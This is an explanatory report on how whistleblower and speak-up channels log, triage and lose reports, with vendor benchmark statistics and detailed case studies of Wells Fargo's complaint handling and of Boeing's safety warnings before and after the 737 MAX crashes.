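# Whistleblower and speak-up channels that reach a person, not only an automated intake system

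## What a speak-up channel is and how a report moves through it

A speak-up channel is any route an organization provides for raising concerns about wrongdoing or danger, such as a telephone hotline, a web form, an ombudsperson (an official who hears complaints independently of management) or a line to the board of directors. A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports such concerns to someone able to act on them. *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines wrongdoing as any act or omission that can cause harm, including harm that has not happened yet, so a warning about a future accident belongs in the channel as much as a tip about theft. Under the guideline, a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the information is true at the time of reporting, so a report based on an honest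 mistake still counts.

Some whistleblowers report openly, under their own names. Others report confidentially, which means the recipient knows their name but shares it only with people who need it. Anonymous whistleblowers give no name. Many people choose anonymity because they fear retaliation, which is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or a poor review. Laws against retaliation cover only protected disclosures, which are reports whose content and recipient meet the conditions of the particular law.

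Most organizations keep at least part of the work in-house. *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* reports a survey of members of ACFE and The IIA, the professional bodies of fraud examiners and internal auditors, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023. Of the 1,600 who answered, 75% worked for an organization with a hotline program. Internal staff alone ran 41% of those programs, an outside firm alone ran 11%, and the two shared the work in 43%; the remaining respondents did not know. Even a fully outsourced hotline needs someone inside the organization to oversee it, most often internal audit (42%), compliance (36%) or the audit committee (36%), the board members who monitor the accounts.

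### Following one report

Suppose a maintenance technician finds that crews on one production line have been switching off a safety interlock to meet output targets. The interlock stops a machine when someone opens its guard.

An employee who witnesses misconduct first has to decide whether to report it, and that decision leaves no record. Half of employees who witness misconduct do not report it, according to Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies. In a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY, 38% of respondents said they had kept quiet because they felt nobody would act on their concerns, and 35% because they worried about their careers.

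If she does speak, she will probably not start with the hotline. *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, reproduces 2021 figures from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research body. Among people who reported misconduct, 44% told a supervisor, 27% a manager, 25% the ethics or compliance department and 24% human resources. A conversation with a supervisor may go unrecorded except in the supervisor's memory, and here the supervisor may be the person pushing the output targets. These are reasons to offer a bypass channel, a route to a person with authority that avoids both the ordinary intake system and the reporter's managers.

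Intake means recording a report. If the technician calls the hotline, an operator types up what she says, usually paraphrasing it, while on the web form she writes the text herself. A compliance or human resources officer enters reports that arrive by email or in conversation. The resulting case entry has a number, a time, the text and any attachments. In automated intake, software does the intake or the triage, and some products use language models to talk to the reporter or summarize the report.

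Triage means deciding how serious a report is, who gets it and how soon. A compliance officer often does this, alone or with a small group. One internal auditor told ACFE and The IIA about a working group from human resources, security, legal, compliance and internal audit that meets regularly and assigns the cases. During triage, staff give the report a category and a priority. If they follow ISO's advice, as the vendor WeMoral summarizes it in *ISO 37002*, they also record the decision.

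The category given to a report can determine who handles it. Suppose the technician's message has four sentences about a foreman who shouted at her and one about the interlock. NAVEX, a hotline vendor, counts each report under its primary issue only, and urges customers to make that the most serious one (*Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, 2026). If whoever does the triage picks the shouting, the report becomes a civility complaint and goes to human resources. It may then become a missed report, which is a serious report that someone or something closes, downgrades or delays, so that nobody able to act sees it in time. Someone can also dismiss a serious report deliberately. A Canadian fraud examiner who has reviewed many companies' processes told ACFE and The IIA that the compliance officer who judges a complaint's merit frequently reports to the chief executive,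 and can reject the complaint without the board knowing.

After triage, the case manager assigns the report to an investigator, typically in human resources for conduct, the safety department for hazards, and internal audit or security for fraud. The record now has an owner and a date. If the report concerns someone senior to that owner, it needs to be escalated, or passed to someone with more authority.

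The investigator interviews people, inspects the line, and files notes and a finding. The finding is "substantiated" if the report proves correct or partly correct, and otherwise "unsubstantiated" or "insufficient information". Anonymity makes this work harder because an investigator who needs to know, for example, which shift switches off the interlock will often get no answer. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, the reporter returned to the system at least once for only 31% of anonymous reports.

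A manager with authority over the people or the equipment, in this case perhaps the plant director, usually chooses the remedy, rather than the investigator. The manager then records an outcome code and sometimes writes a memo.

The technician should then get feedback. The case manager usually writes it, using the hotline's message box if the technician is anonymous, and the system keeps a copy. WeMoral quotes the ISO guideline as suggesting an immediate automated acknowledgement and a personal message within three working days. Mitratech's *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026) summarizes the European Union's whistleblower directive as requiring acknowledgement within seven days and meaningful feedback within three months. One American risk professional told ACFE and The IIA that they had reported a personnel matter, never learned whether anything came of it, and trusted the program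 less afterwards.

Finally, the head of compliance or internal audit summarizes the period's cases for the board or its audit committee, often every quarter. The records of this step are a set of slides and a line in the minutes. US law also requires the audit committees of listed companies to have procedures for receiving accounting complaints. According to Mitratech, another vendor, boards increasingly ask for high-level dashboards instead of operational detail. On such a dashboard, the technician's warning appears only as one more case in the count for "health and safety" or for civility complaints.

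### Logged, read, understood, acted on

Each of these steps can be properly recorded while the interlock stays off. Anyone judging a channel therefore has to ask separately whether a report was logged, read, understood and acted on.

| Condition | What has happened | Good evidence for it | Weak evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | The report is in a record with a number and a date | The case entry | An automated "thank you" page |
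| Read | A person has gone through the reporter's own words | That person knows details found only in the original | A time stamp for opening the file, or a summary |
| Understood | That person grasps what the danger is, whom it threatens and how soon | A restatement that the reporter accepts as right | A category and a severity code |
| Acted on | Someone with authority has checked the claim and, if it was true, removed or reduced the danger | The changed machine, procedure or order | The status "closed" |

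A manager can also act on a report without understanding it. If the manager disciplines one operator for switching off the interlock but leaves the output target unchanged, the next operator has the same reason to switch it off.

A case marked "closed" may still be unresolved. NAVEX found that roughly 15% to 25% of cases in 2025, depending on the category, closed within a day of arrival. Some of these were finished, but often the compliance office had only referred the case to another department, where it stayed open but the office could no longer see it.

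Outcome codes are also a poor guide to whether a hazard was fixed. In NAVEX's figures, 22.4% of substantiated reports about environment, health and safety ended in "No Action", against 13.7% of substantiated reports overall. The other outcomes are discipline, separation (the person leaves), training, policy change, referral and "other", and none of these fits a repaired machine well. The 22.4% may therefore include both hazards that a crew fixed without anyone being punished and hazards that nobody fixed, and the published figures do not separate them.

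Organizations more often track how many complaints they receive than what happens to them. Among executives and directors who responded to a survey by ACFE and The IIA, 66% said their organization tracked the number of complaints per period, and 47% said it tracked the percentage investigated or substantiated. Only 39% of programs underwent formal audits.

Direct human receipt means that a named person with authority to act reads or hears the report in the reporter's own words before any software can close, rewrite or downgrade it. This makes it possible for the person to understand the report and act on it, but doesn't guarantee that they will. An organization can check for direct human receipt with a planted report, a realistic test report sent through a channel to see whether it reaches the right person.

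### Current volumes, and what the figures leave out

Most current statistics come from companies that sell hotlines or case-management software and publish data from their customers. The largest dataset is NAVEX's, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. For most measures, NAVEX calculates a figure for each organization and then takes the median, or middle value.

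The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record. The overall rate across all 77 million employees was about 3.1 per 100, nearly twice the median, because a minority of organizations received very large numbers of reports.

Of all reports in the data, 33.8% came by web and 25.4% by phone. The other 40.8% came by routes such as email, letters, walk-ins and conversations with managers. The shares vary considerably by vendor. Mitratech counted 42% by web and 39% by phone among 49,189 reports, while the hotline provider Safecall (2026) puts the web share at 71%. Each vendor's data mainly cover the channels it runs or records, so none of these figures is a neutral estimate of how employees prefer to speak up.

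Anonymous reports made up 55% of all reports at the median organization in NAVEX's data and 56% of Safecall's cases. NAVEX's median anonymous share varied widely by route, with 71% for web reports, 50% for phone reports and 3% for the other routes.

The median substantiation rate was 44%, but the rate was higher for safety reports. Among allegations with a finding, investigators substantiated 64% of those about health and safety, 69% of those about product quality and safety, and 83% of those about an imminent threat. These three figures are shares of all such allegations, not medians. On these figures, a person doing triage would probably be wrong to assume that a safety warning is mistaken.

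The median time to close a report rose from 21 days to 28. The vendor Ethico (2026) reports an average of 24 days. Closure time varies more by region than by vendor. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights 2026* (2026) reports a median of 26 days in North America and 51 in Europe.

These numbers have gaps that matter for safety. NAVEX excludes organizations with fewer than ten reports in the year, which may include those with the least-used channels. North America accounts for 82% of its reports. The substantiation rate excludes cases closed for insufficient information. The figures also don't show whether a person with authority read each report.

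The biggest omission is misconduct that people saw but did not report through a channel. In an international survey of more than 12,000 employees by the Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute, described in The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024), 25% had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity at work in the past year. If half of them told someone, in line with Ethisphere's figure, there would be about 12 reporters per 100 employees, compared with 1.65 logged reports per 100. The comparison is crude because the samples differ and several people may witness the same event, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many spoken concerns are never recorded.

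### The invented company

The technician's employer will serve for later calculations. It has 20,000 employees and receives 300 reports a year, of which 3 are serious safety warnings. Its rate is 1.5 reports per 100 employees, and NAVEX's medians for 2025 put that in context:

| Comparison group | Reports per 100 employees | Equivalent at 20,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company | 1.50 | 300 |
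| All organizations | 1.65 | 330 |
| Organizations with 10,000–49,999 employees | 1.22 | 244 |
| Organizations that track web and phone reports only | 1.06 | 212 |
| Organizations that track every source | 2.36 | 472 |
| North America | 1.86 | 372 |
| Europe | 0.77 | 154 |

So the company is slightly below the overall median and somewhat above the median for its size. We can't infer much about its health from either fact because, as Mitratech points out, a low count can mean that little is wrong or that people are afraid to report, and a rise can mean growing risk or growing confidence in the system. But the comparison does show that 300 reports a year is a realistic workload. That is a little more than one each working day, few enough for one person to read them all.

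The figure of 3 serious warnings is an assumption, because no benchmark breaks reports down by severity. The nearest figures are NAVEX's shares for health and safety (6.60% of reports), product quality and safety (0.69%) and imminent threats (0.43%). Applied to 300 reports, these shares give about 23 safety reports a year, so the assumption treats roughly one in eight of them as serious. If the company handled the other 297 reports perfectly but lost all 3 serious warnings, its success rate would still be 99%.

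## How Wells Fargo recorded complaints without fixing their cause

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, disciplined employees thousands of times without changing the sales goals that led to their misconduct. Many branch employees could not meet these goals honestly, and some opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for. For years, colleagues reported this through the bank's hotline. The bank logged the reports, investigated some of them and fired the employees it caught, but kept the goals until October 2016.

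Much of the public record comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020) accused five former executives of letting the misconduct continue. It contains allegations, though many of them quote emails or sworn testimony. In January 2025, after a 38-day hearing, the Comptroller, who heads the agency, made findings against three of the five. One *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* covers Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch business's risk officer, and another covers two auditors, David Julian and Paul McLinko. The OCC both brought the case and decided it, and the findings had to be more likely true than not. They focus on 2013 to 2016, so most of the account of earlier years is still allegation.

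| Executive | Role | Penalty sought in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the Community Bank, which ran the branches | $25 million | Settled |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Risk officer of the Community Bank | $5 million | $10 million and a ban from banking |
| James Strother | General counsel | $5 million | Settled |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million and a cease-and-desist order |
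| Paul McLinko | Audit director for the Community Bank | $500,000 | $1.5 million and a cease-and-desist order |

Federal appeals courts can review such decisions, so the 2025 findings may not be the last word.

### The 2004 report

In 2004 the bank's Corporate Investigations department, which looked into employee misconduct, wrote a report on "gaming", the in-house word for faking sales. The OCC alleged that the investigators had found a 979% rise in gaming cases between 2000 and 2004. Dismissals had risen nearly as fast, and the cases came from all over the country. In almost every case, the employees said they had cheated because they expected the bank to fire them if they missed their goals.

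The investigators recommended removing that threat. They also noted that the bank kept losing when dismissed employees claimed unemployment benefits. In Washington State it had not won a decision in three years, and one judge said it was supposed to be a bank, "not a used car lot".

So the investigators already had a count, a cause and a remedy. The chief security officer gave the report to the deputy general counsel, and the public version of the charges names no more senior recipient. According to the OCC, it took the bank twelve years to tell managers that they could no longer fire people for missing sales goals, and by then it had already dropped the goals.

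### What happened to an EthicsLine report

EthicsLine was Wells Fargo's 24-hour hotline and website for reporting misconduct. The OCC alleged that employee complaints to EthicsLine rose every year from 2006 to 2014, and that lack of customer consent was already a main theme by 2007. In 2025, the OCC found that about half of all complaints concerned "sales integrity", the bank's category for faked or manipulated sales.

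Many of these complaints went to the Sales and Service Conduct Oversight Team, which was part of the Community Bank itself. Russ Anderson had managed the team since January 2012. She reported to Tolstedt, who was responsible for the sales goals. According to the OCC, Corporate Investigations had warned auditors in 2011 that some of the Community Bank's controls amounted to "the fox guarding the hen house".

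The team passed the most serious allegations straight to Corporate Investigations and screened the rest by fixed rules, which the OCC set out in detail. When someone accused a banker of opening an unauthorized checking or savings account, the team looked up how many of that banker's new accounts lacked a customer signature:

- Below 15%, with no customer complaints, the team closed the allegation as a "non-issue".
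- Between 15% and 40%, the team closed it and emailed the banker's managers to recommend training.
- Above 40%, or with more than 100 unsigned accounts, the team telephoned some of the banker's customers, which it called polling.

The team spoke to at most five customers and generally referred a case to Corporate Investigations only if three of them confirmed a problem. One confirmation was enough in some cases, such as a confirmed case of a falsified record.

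These rules could miss a lot of misconduct. A check for missing signatures would probably miss a banker who forged them. Polling customers was also a weak test. Suppose a banker had faked a share *p* of their accounts, and the team reached five randomly chosen customers who all remembered correctly. The chance that at least three would confirm a problem is 10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵, which is about 6% if the banker faked one account in five and 50% if they faked half.

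In 2014 the team received 10,964 allegations, from EthicsLine and other sources, that did not need direct referral. It sent 693 of them, about 6%, on to Corporate Investigations. The share was about the same in 2013, when it sent on 641 of 10,316. Some of the other 94% may have been true, because the team closed many complaints under the rules without anyone asking a customer. The rules also had staff assess one banker at a time. If everyone in a district was cheating moderately, each complaint could fall below the cut-offs, and nothing in the criteria prompted staff to ask about the sales goals.

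### Half of 7,000 complaints

In August 2013 a committee of senior executives that oversaw the handling of employee misconduct, whose members included Strother and Julian, received a presentation of the complaint data. The OCC alleged that the data showed that Corporate Investigations had investigated more than 7,000 EthicsLine complaints, that about half concerned sales integrity, and that such cases were increasing. In 2025 the OCC found that the presentation had shown cases in every region of the Community Bank, most commonly about customer consent.

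According to the OCC, a presentation at the same committee meeting also raised the possibility that the business was creating an environment in which employees "must commit misconduct". The agency alleged that Julian took no meaningful action afterwards.

The bank's complaint categories probably made the cause harder to see. "Sales integrity violation" describes what an employee did. A committee that sees only a total for each type of violation learns how many people broke a rule, and will naturally think of discipline and training. To find the cause, someone had to compare the cases with the sales goals.

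The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, includes consultants' comparison of the bank's sales goals with signs of misconduct. As the goals became harder to reach, allegations and dismissals rose, and the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial amount fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The consultants used the bank's own data, so its staff could have made the same comparison years earlier.

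The consultants also found that allegations and dismissals fell steadily after the end of 2013, but this doesn't establish that misconduct fell. The OCC pointed to rising hotline and case figures in 2015 and 2016, and to a 2015 consultants' report that employees were not consistently reporting ethics issues to EthicsLine.

### One dismissal at a time

When investigators confirmed an allegation, the bank generally fired the employee. By April 2014, as Russ Anderson admitted, the Community Bank's leaders were telling the company's risk committee that they dismissed 1,000 to 2,000 people a year, or 1% to 2% of the workforce, for sales-related wrongdoing. A case file that ends in a dismissal looks complete because it contains an allegation, a finding and an outcome. By most of the usual measures, such as the number of complaints investigated and substantiated, the process was working.

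Firing an employee left the same sales goal in place for the next one. The Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo concluded that the bank had generally dismissed offenders without considering why they had broken the rules or whether managers had created the conditions for it. Tolstedt and her senior colleagues were unwilling to see the problem as systemic, no matter how many people they fired.

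Some of the people handling the cases noticed the repetition. In November 2013 Michael Bacon, who ran Corporate Investigations, asked whether they really needed "a monthly report to tell us we have a systemic issue". The next month Susan Nelson, a human resources manager, complained about spending hours in meetings on the "same issues- different names again and again". The OCC quoted both emails. It also quoted Russ Anderson's testimony that 3,477 dismissals between January 2013 and January 2016 "didn't concern" her.

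The bank was also still firing people for selling too little, about 8,520 of them from 2011 to the third quarter of 2016, according to the OCC. Employees could therefore lose their jobs for missing the goal or for cheating to meet it, and the bank was unlikely to catch those who cheated.

In 2012 an employee wrote a letter to Tolstedt and Strother, which the OCC later quoted in its charges. The employee did not want an investigation of their own store, district or region, because the root of the problem was upper management, which had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. The letter was in the employee's own words and went to executives with the authority to act, without passing through any software. If they read it, the complaint reached a person directly, but the goals stayed in place.

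The large number of dismissals also makes retaliation hard to detect. None of the 2020 charges against the five executives was for punishing EthicsLine callers, so the case does not settle whether managers did. A reviewer could look for employees who lost their jobs soon after calling, but a manager who wanted to get rid of a caller could record the reason as a missed sales goal. The reviewer would need to compare callers with colleagues who had missed their goals by as much but had not called. That comparison would still leave out anonymous callers whose managers had guessed who they were.

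### Why auditors rated the controls "Effective"

The bank's internal auditors were supposed to tell the board whether the bank's controls worked. The OCC alleged that the auditors gave their highest rating, "effective", to the controls on incentive pay in October 2012 and to the sales-integrity controls in December 2013. The *Los Angeles Times* published two articles about the sales pressure and the cheating in October and December 2013. In March 2016, ten months after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, the auditors gave the same rating to the controls on opening accounts.

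The charges do not include the auditors' reasons for these ratings, but the OCC's 2025 findings partly explain them. The OCC found that from 2014 through 2016 the audit plans did not adequately cover the control weaknesses that led to misconduct in the branches. It also found that McLinko had failed to stay independent of the business he audited.

The auditors had information about the cause. In January 2013 one of McLinko's own staff passed on Bacon's view that much of the misconduct came from sales goals and pressure. A likely explanation for the failure is that the auditors checked procedures without checking whether the procedures reduced the misconduct. A complaint process can easily pass that kind of audit, because a sample of files will show staff logging each allegation, applying the screening rules and recording an outcome, as the written procedure requires.

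According to the OCC, corporate staff relied on the ratings when they wrote annual memos on risk and executive pay. In the memos from 2014 through 2016, they rated the Community Bank's management of sales risk "satisfactory" and recommended no effect on Tolstedt's pay.

### A threshold that could find only a few people

The bank could also detect misconduct without anyone speaking up. In 2013 the oversight team began searching account data for signs of "simulated funding", in which an employee moved a customer's money into a new account and back out to make the account look used. At first the team flagged employees who had opened at least 50 such accounts in five months, or smaller numbers in most of those months.

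The OCC alleged that this first search led to about 35 dismissals, that some of the dismissed employees talked to the *Los Angeles Times*, and that the Community Bank then paused the monitoring to limit further dismissals. The pause lasted from December 2013 to July 2014.

When the search resumed, the team used a percentile. In effect, it ranked the employees who showed the warning sign by how often they showed it, and picked out only those above the 99.99th percentile, which is the top 0.01%. In April 2015 it lowered the threshold to the 99.95th percentile, the top 0.05%. The OCC alleged that about 30,000 employees a month showed the sign, which gives:

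| Threshold | Calculation | Average per month in the 2020 charges | Average per month in the 2025 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01%, from July 2014 | 30,000 × 0.0001 = 3 | 3 | About 4 |
| Top 0.05%, from April 2015 | 30,000 × 0.0005 = 15 | 15 to 18 | About 18 |

The small differences are probably due to changes in the number of employees showing the sign. Lowering the threshold multiplied the referrals by five but still left out 29,985 of the 30,000 employees who showed it. The sign didn't prove misconduct, since some of the transfers may have been legitimate. But if 1,000 to 2,000 people were 1% to 2% of the Community Bank's workforce, that division had about 100,000 employees. Around 30% of them therefore showed the sign in a given month, while the team initially picked out 0.003% of the workforce.

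Another problem with a percentile is that it fixes in advance the share of people the search can flag. If every banker on the list had doubled their suspicious transfers, the ranking would have stayed the same and the team would still have flagged three people. The earlier rule of 50 accounts was very lenient, but it would have caught more people as cheating increased.

The OCC checked the bank's monitoring against a later estimate by the accounting firm PwC, which identified about 1 million potentially unauthorized accounts with simulated funding between January 2013 and September 2016. The monitoring caught roughly 700 employees, who had opened perhaps 24,500 such accounts, or about 2.4% of PwC's total. Both account totals are rough, because PwC included accounts it could not rule out and the OCC extrapolated the 24,500. The OCC concluded that the controls were ineffective even if PwC's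 figure was too high.

Workload seems to have been one reason for the narrow threshold. According to the OCC, a former head of financial crimes risk testified that Russ Anderson had told him a big change would identify many more people than her team could reasonably handle. Any triage team with limited staff has to prioritize, but the bank's account of the problem's size left out the cases this team didn't examine.

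### The May 2015 memo

After the Los Angeles lawsuit, the board's Risk Committee told Tolstedt to explain the sales problem. Her team and the bank's lawyers prepared a memo for a meeting on May 19, 2015. The OCC alleged that they named "intentional team member misconduct" as the root cause, arguing that only a small percentage of employees had engaged in "outlier behavior". They did not tell the committee that an outlier was someone above the 99.99th or 99.95th percentile.

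That argument was circular. The bank had chosen a filter that could flag only a handful of employees, and the memo cited that small number as evidence that few had cheated. Even if all of the roughly 100,000 employees had shown the warning sign, the top 0.01% would have been about ten people.

The memo also reported 230 dismissals connected with the bank's review, although executives had heard in April 2014 that the figure was 1,000 to 2,000 a year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, had told Tolstedt that the committee wanted to know how many products employees had sold without consent and how many people the bank had dismissed. The OCC alleged that the final version left this information out, and that Russ Anderson had pushed to remove dismissal data. Stumpf later agreed under oath that the memo misled the board, intentionally or not.

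These claims about the memo come from the charges. In 2025 the OCC found that, in the same month as the memo, Russ Anderson reported 190 dismissals to its examiners when she knew of at least 1,000 a year, and that she did not disclose the thresholds. She argued that nobody had asked about thresholds. The OCC rejected that defense because an examiner had asked her how the bank detected the misconduct.

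### What the board knew

On September 8, 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Los Angeles City Attorney. Five days later it announced that it would end the sales goals.

Wells Fargo's independent directors wrote that nobody had identified sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014. Management said in early 2015 that its corrective action was working, and the board learned only through the 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people. According to the OCC, however, the board had been getting regular reports since 2005.

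The independent directors and the OCC each had a reason to prefer their own version. The directors were judging their own board, although an outside law firm conducted 100 interviews for them and searched more than 35 million documents. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. The OCC had supervised the bank throughout and known of 700 complaints.

Some of the OCC's evidence supports the directors. In 2020 the OCC alleged that none of the five executives escalated the problem to the board. It also quoted the former chair of the Risk Committee, who said that Tolstedt's presentation in April 2015 had left the committee's members no better informed about the scope of the problem.

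Other evidence suggests that directors had more information. The OCC accepted testimony that the head of financial crimes risk told the board's audit committee that the Community Bank was dismissing 14 people per business day, or about 3,500 a year. Russ Anderson told him she was disappointed that he had shared the figure, which she said "lacked context". The bank's chief risk officer testified that he first heard of the thresholds at the Risk Committee's meeting in April 2015, a month before the memo, though it is unclear how much the directors learned about them there.

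The two accounts may be compatible, since directors could have received regular counts of complaints and dismissals without anyone telling them that the sales goals were the cause. Whatever their legal duties were then, a figure like 14 dismissals a day was reason enough to ask why so many employees were breaking the same rules.

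## How safety concerns were raised and lost at Boeing

Boeing employees had several ways to report a safety concern, and many preferred to tell a manager. Some warnings never entered a reporting system, unlike the thousands of complaints logged by Wells Fargo's hotline, which investigators could later count. One warning that did enter a system at Boeing reportedly went to the managers it was about.

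Two crashes led Congress to investigate how Boeing handled warnings. In October 2018 a nearly new 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Both times, faulty sensor data set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee published its findings in 2020.

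### Ed Pierson's warnings about the 737 factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington. He testified to Congress that by June 2018, more than ten times the normal number of jobs were behind schedule and quality defects had risen by over 30% (Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*). Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Pierson feared that exhausted employees would build hazards into the aircraft, and recommended stopping the line until the workers caught up.

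He skipped several levels of management and took his warning to the head of the 737 program. Over the next 15 months he wrote to almost everyone with the power to act on it:

| Date | Recipient | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2018 | Scott Campbell, general manager of the 737 program | Replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but did not address the proposal to stop the line |
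| July 18, 2018 | Campbell, in person | Refused to stop the line, but promised to have staff look for safety risks |
| December 19, 2018 | Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | Passed the matter to Boeing's lawyers, who telephoned Pierson in January |
| January–February 2019 | Boeing's general counsel and a deputy | Wrote that Boeing's data gave no sign of hidden quality or safety problems |
| February 19, 2019 | The board of directors, whose safety oversight shareholders later challenged in a Delaware court | Had not replied when the second aircraft crashed on March 10 |
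| March–August 2019 | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents | Interviewed him, then wrote that his concerns were outside its role in the crash investigations |
| September 2019 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers | Treated his letter as a report to its own safety hotline |

The warning reached Campbell directly, and he replied within a day. But he did not have to give reasons for rejecting the main recommendation, and nobody else was responsible for checking whether he kept his promise. Pierson put the promise in an email the next day. Campbell answered that he was already taking action but did not list any measures. Pierson retired two weeks later, and to his knowledge Boeing never carried out the analysis.

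Boeing's lawyers asked Pierson how he would investigate. He suggested a team that would study production data and interview factory employees. The lawyers told him instead that inspections and other company data had revealed nothing wrong. That answer was weak because Pierson had warned that tired employees were likely to miss inspections and leave paperwork incomplete, so data from those inspections could not settle whether he was right.

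Later reporting supported his description of the factory. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee cited a September 2018 *Seattle Times* article reporting that the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule. Some work groups had asked about pausing the line, and managers refused.

Nobody has established that these conditions contributed to the crashes. The committee's account of the accidents centers on the design of MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. Pierson had no part in that design, but he argued that investigators still needed to explain why sensors had failed on such new aircraft. Mechanics had removed a defective sensor from the Indonesian aircraft before its last flight, so that particular sensor can't have misled the pilots on the day of the crash. Pierson may therefore have been right about conditions in the factory but wrong about their role in the accidents,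 though Boeing had good reason to investigate either way.

### An engineer's complaint about the 737 MAX

Another warning began as a design proposal. Aircraft normally measure their speed with small tubes on the nose. These tubes can fail, so some Boeing engineers wanted the 737 MAX to have a backup called synthetic airspeed, which calculates the speed from other data, such as GPS readings. Boeing's 787 already had it, and in March 2014 an internal document recommended adding it to the 737.

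According to an internal complaint that one of the engineers later filed, employees raised the idea with managers three times. The managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might require more pilot training. The *Seattle Times*, which obtained the complaint, reported that Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, made the decision. Emails from 2013 support the claim about training. In them, a Boeing pilot warned that the feature would "likely jeopardize" the goal of keeping training requirements low.

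The engineer filed the complaint only after the crashes and wrote that "the fear of retaliation is high". In June 2020 the engineer wrote to a Senate committee, alleging that a manager had argued against the feature in 2015 by saying people had to die before Boeing would change things.

Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the 737 MAX program, told House investigators that he first learned of the proposal from the press. He said Boeing had a very detailed process for design changes and sometimes rejected them because of schedule, cost or lack of need. If his account is right, the proposal stopped one level below him. The managers had apparently treated it as an ordinary cost-benefit trade-off, so nobody had to escalate it as a safety concern.

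Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented either crash. The House committee thought it could have given the pilots in Indonesia another clue that a sensor had failed. The pilots in Ethiopia diagnosed the problem correctly without it and still lost control.

In 2019 Boeing changed the route such a dispute would take. All its engineers now report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. The chief engineer also reviews all safety reports, which gives engineers a way around a program manager who has a budget and a deadline to meet.

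### Two complaints about missing parts

When a part is defective or lacks the right documents, Boeing's staff are supposed to mark it red and lock it away so that nobody installs it. *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), a memo by the majority party's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes two employees at different factories who said this system had broken down. The inquiry began after another whistleblower, Sam Salehpour, alleged that Boeing took shortcuts in building the 787 and 777.

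John Barnett, a quality manager in South Carolina, testified that production workers had keys to a locked area and were using scrapped parts. He also said his superiors told him to falsify records of missing parts, refused to report the losses to the FAA, and retaliated against him for objecting.

Barnett complained to the FAA in January 2017. Two months later the agency concluded that Boeing's staff had not followed the approved procedures and had lost 53 parts. The number may have been higher, because Boeing had checked 45 records and had 176 left to check. These figures came from Boeing's own investigation, so the company was able to find the records of the missing parts once it looked. The FAA confirmed the losses but not the alleged order to falsify records. Barnett's retaliation case was still open in June 2024, three months after his death.

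Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator in Renton, filed a report through Speak Up, Boeing's official online system for safety, quality and ethics concerns, launched in 2019. He alleged that the 737 program was losing hundreds of defective parts, and that in August 2023 a senior manager ordered staff to delete records of such parts. He also alleged that months passed without visible action, and that Boeing then sent his report to the group of managers he had complained about.

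In June 2024, a Boeing whistleblower filed a claim with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles complaints under the aviation whistleblower law. Boeing said it was reviewing his claims, Fortune (2024) reported. At a Senate hearing that week, David Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, said he had never spoken with any of the company's whistleblowers, but agreed that doing so would be a good idea, according to another Fortune article (2024).

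Mohawk's account of what happened to his report remains an allegation, but an expert panel had already warned that Boeing's procedures allowed something similar.

### What the 2024 expert panel found

Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture in a 2020 law passed after the crashes. The FAA chose the experts, who worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Their report is the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

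The panel conducted more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA, each at least an hour long. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member and came from six locations. The panel also analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions, and more than 4,000 pages of company documents.

This is good evidence that the problems existed across the company, but weaker evidence of how common they were, because the experts relied mainly on qualitative methods. Boeing also arranged the interviews, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

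The panel found that managers who decided employees' pay, promotions and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the organization. Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. Employees had expressed similar worries in a 2016 internal survey. DeFazio and Larsen, two leaders of the House investigation, told colleagues that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

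The experts also couldn't identify one clear and consistent process for reporting safety concerns, and employees did not understand which system to use or when. Boeing's policy named Speak Up as a preferred method, but employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous and would rather tell their managers.

The experts could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns employees raised with their managers. These concerns did not consistently enter the company's safety management system, its process for identifying hazards and controlling risks. People who filed a report did not consistently learn the outcome.

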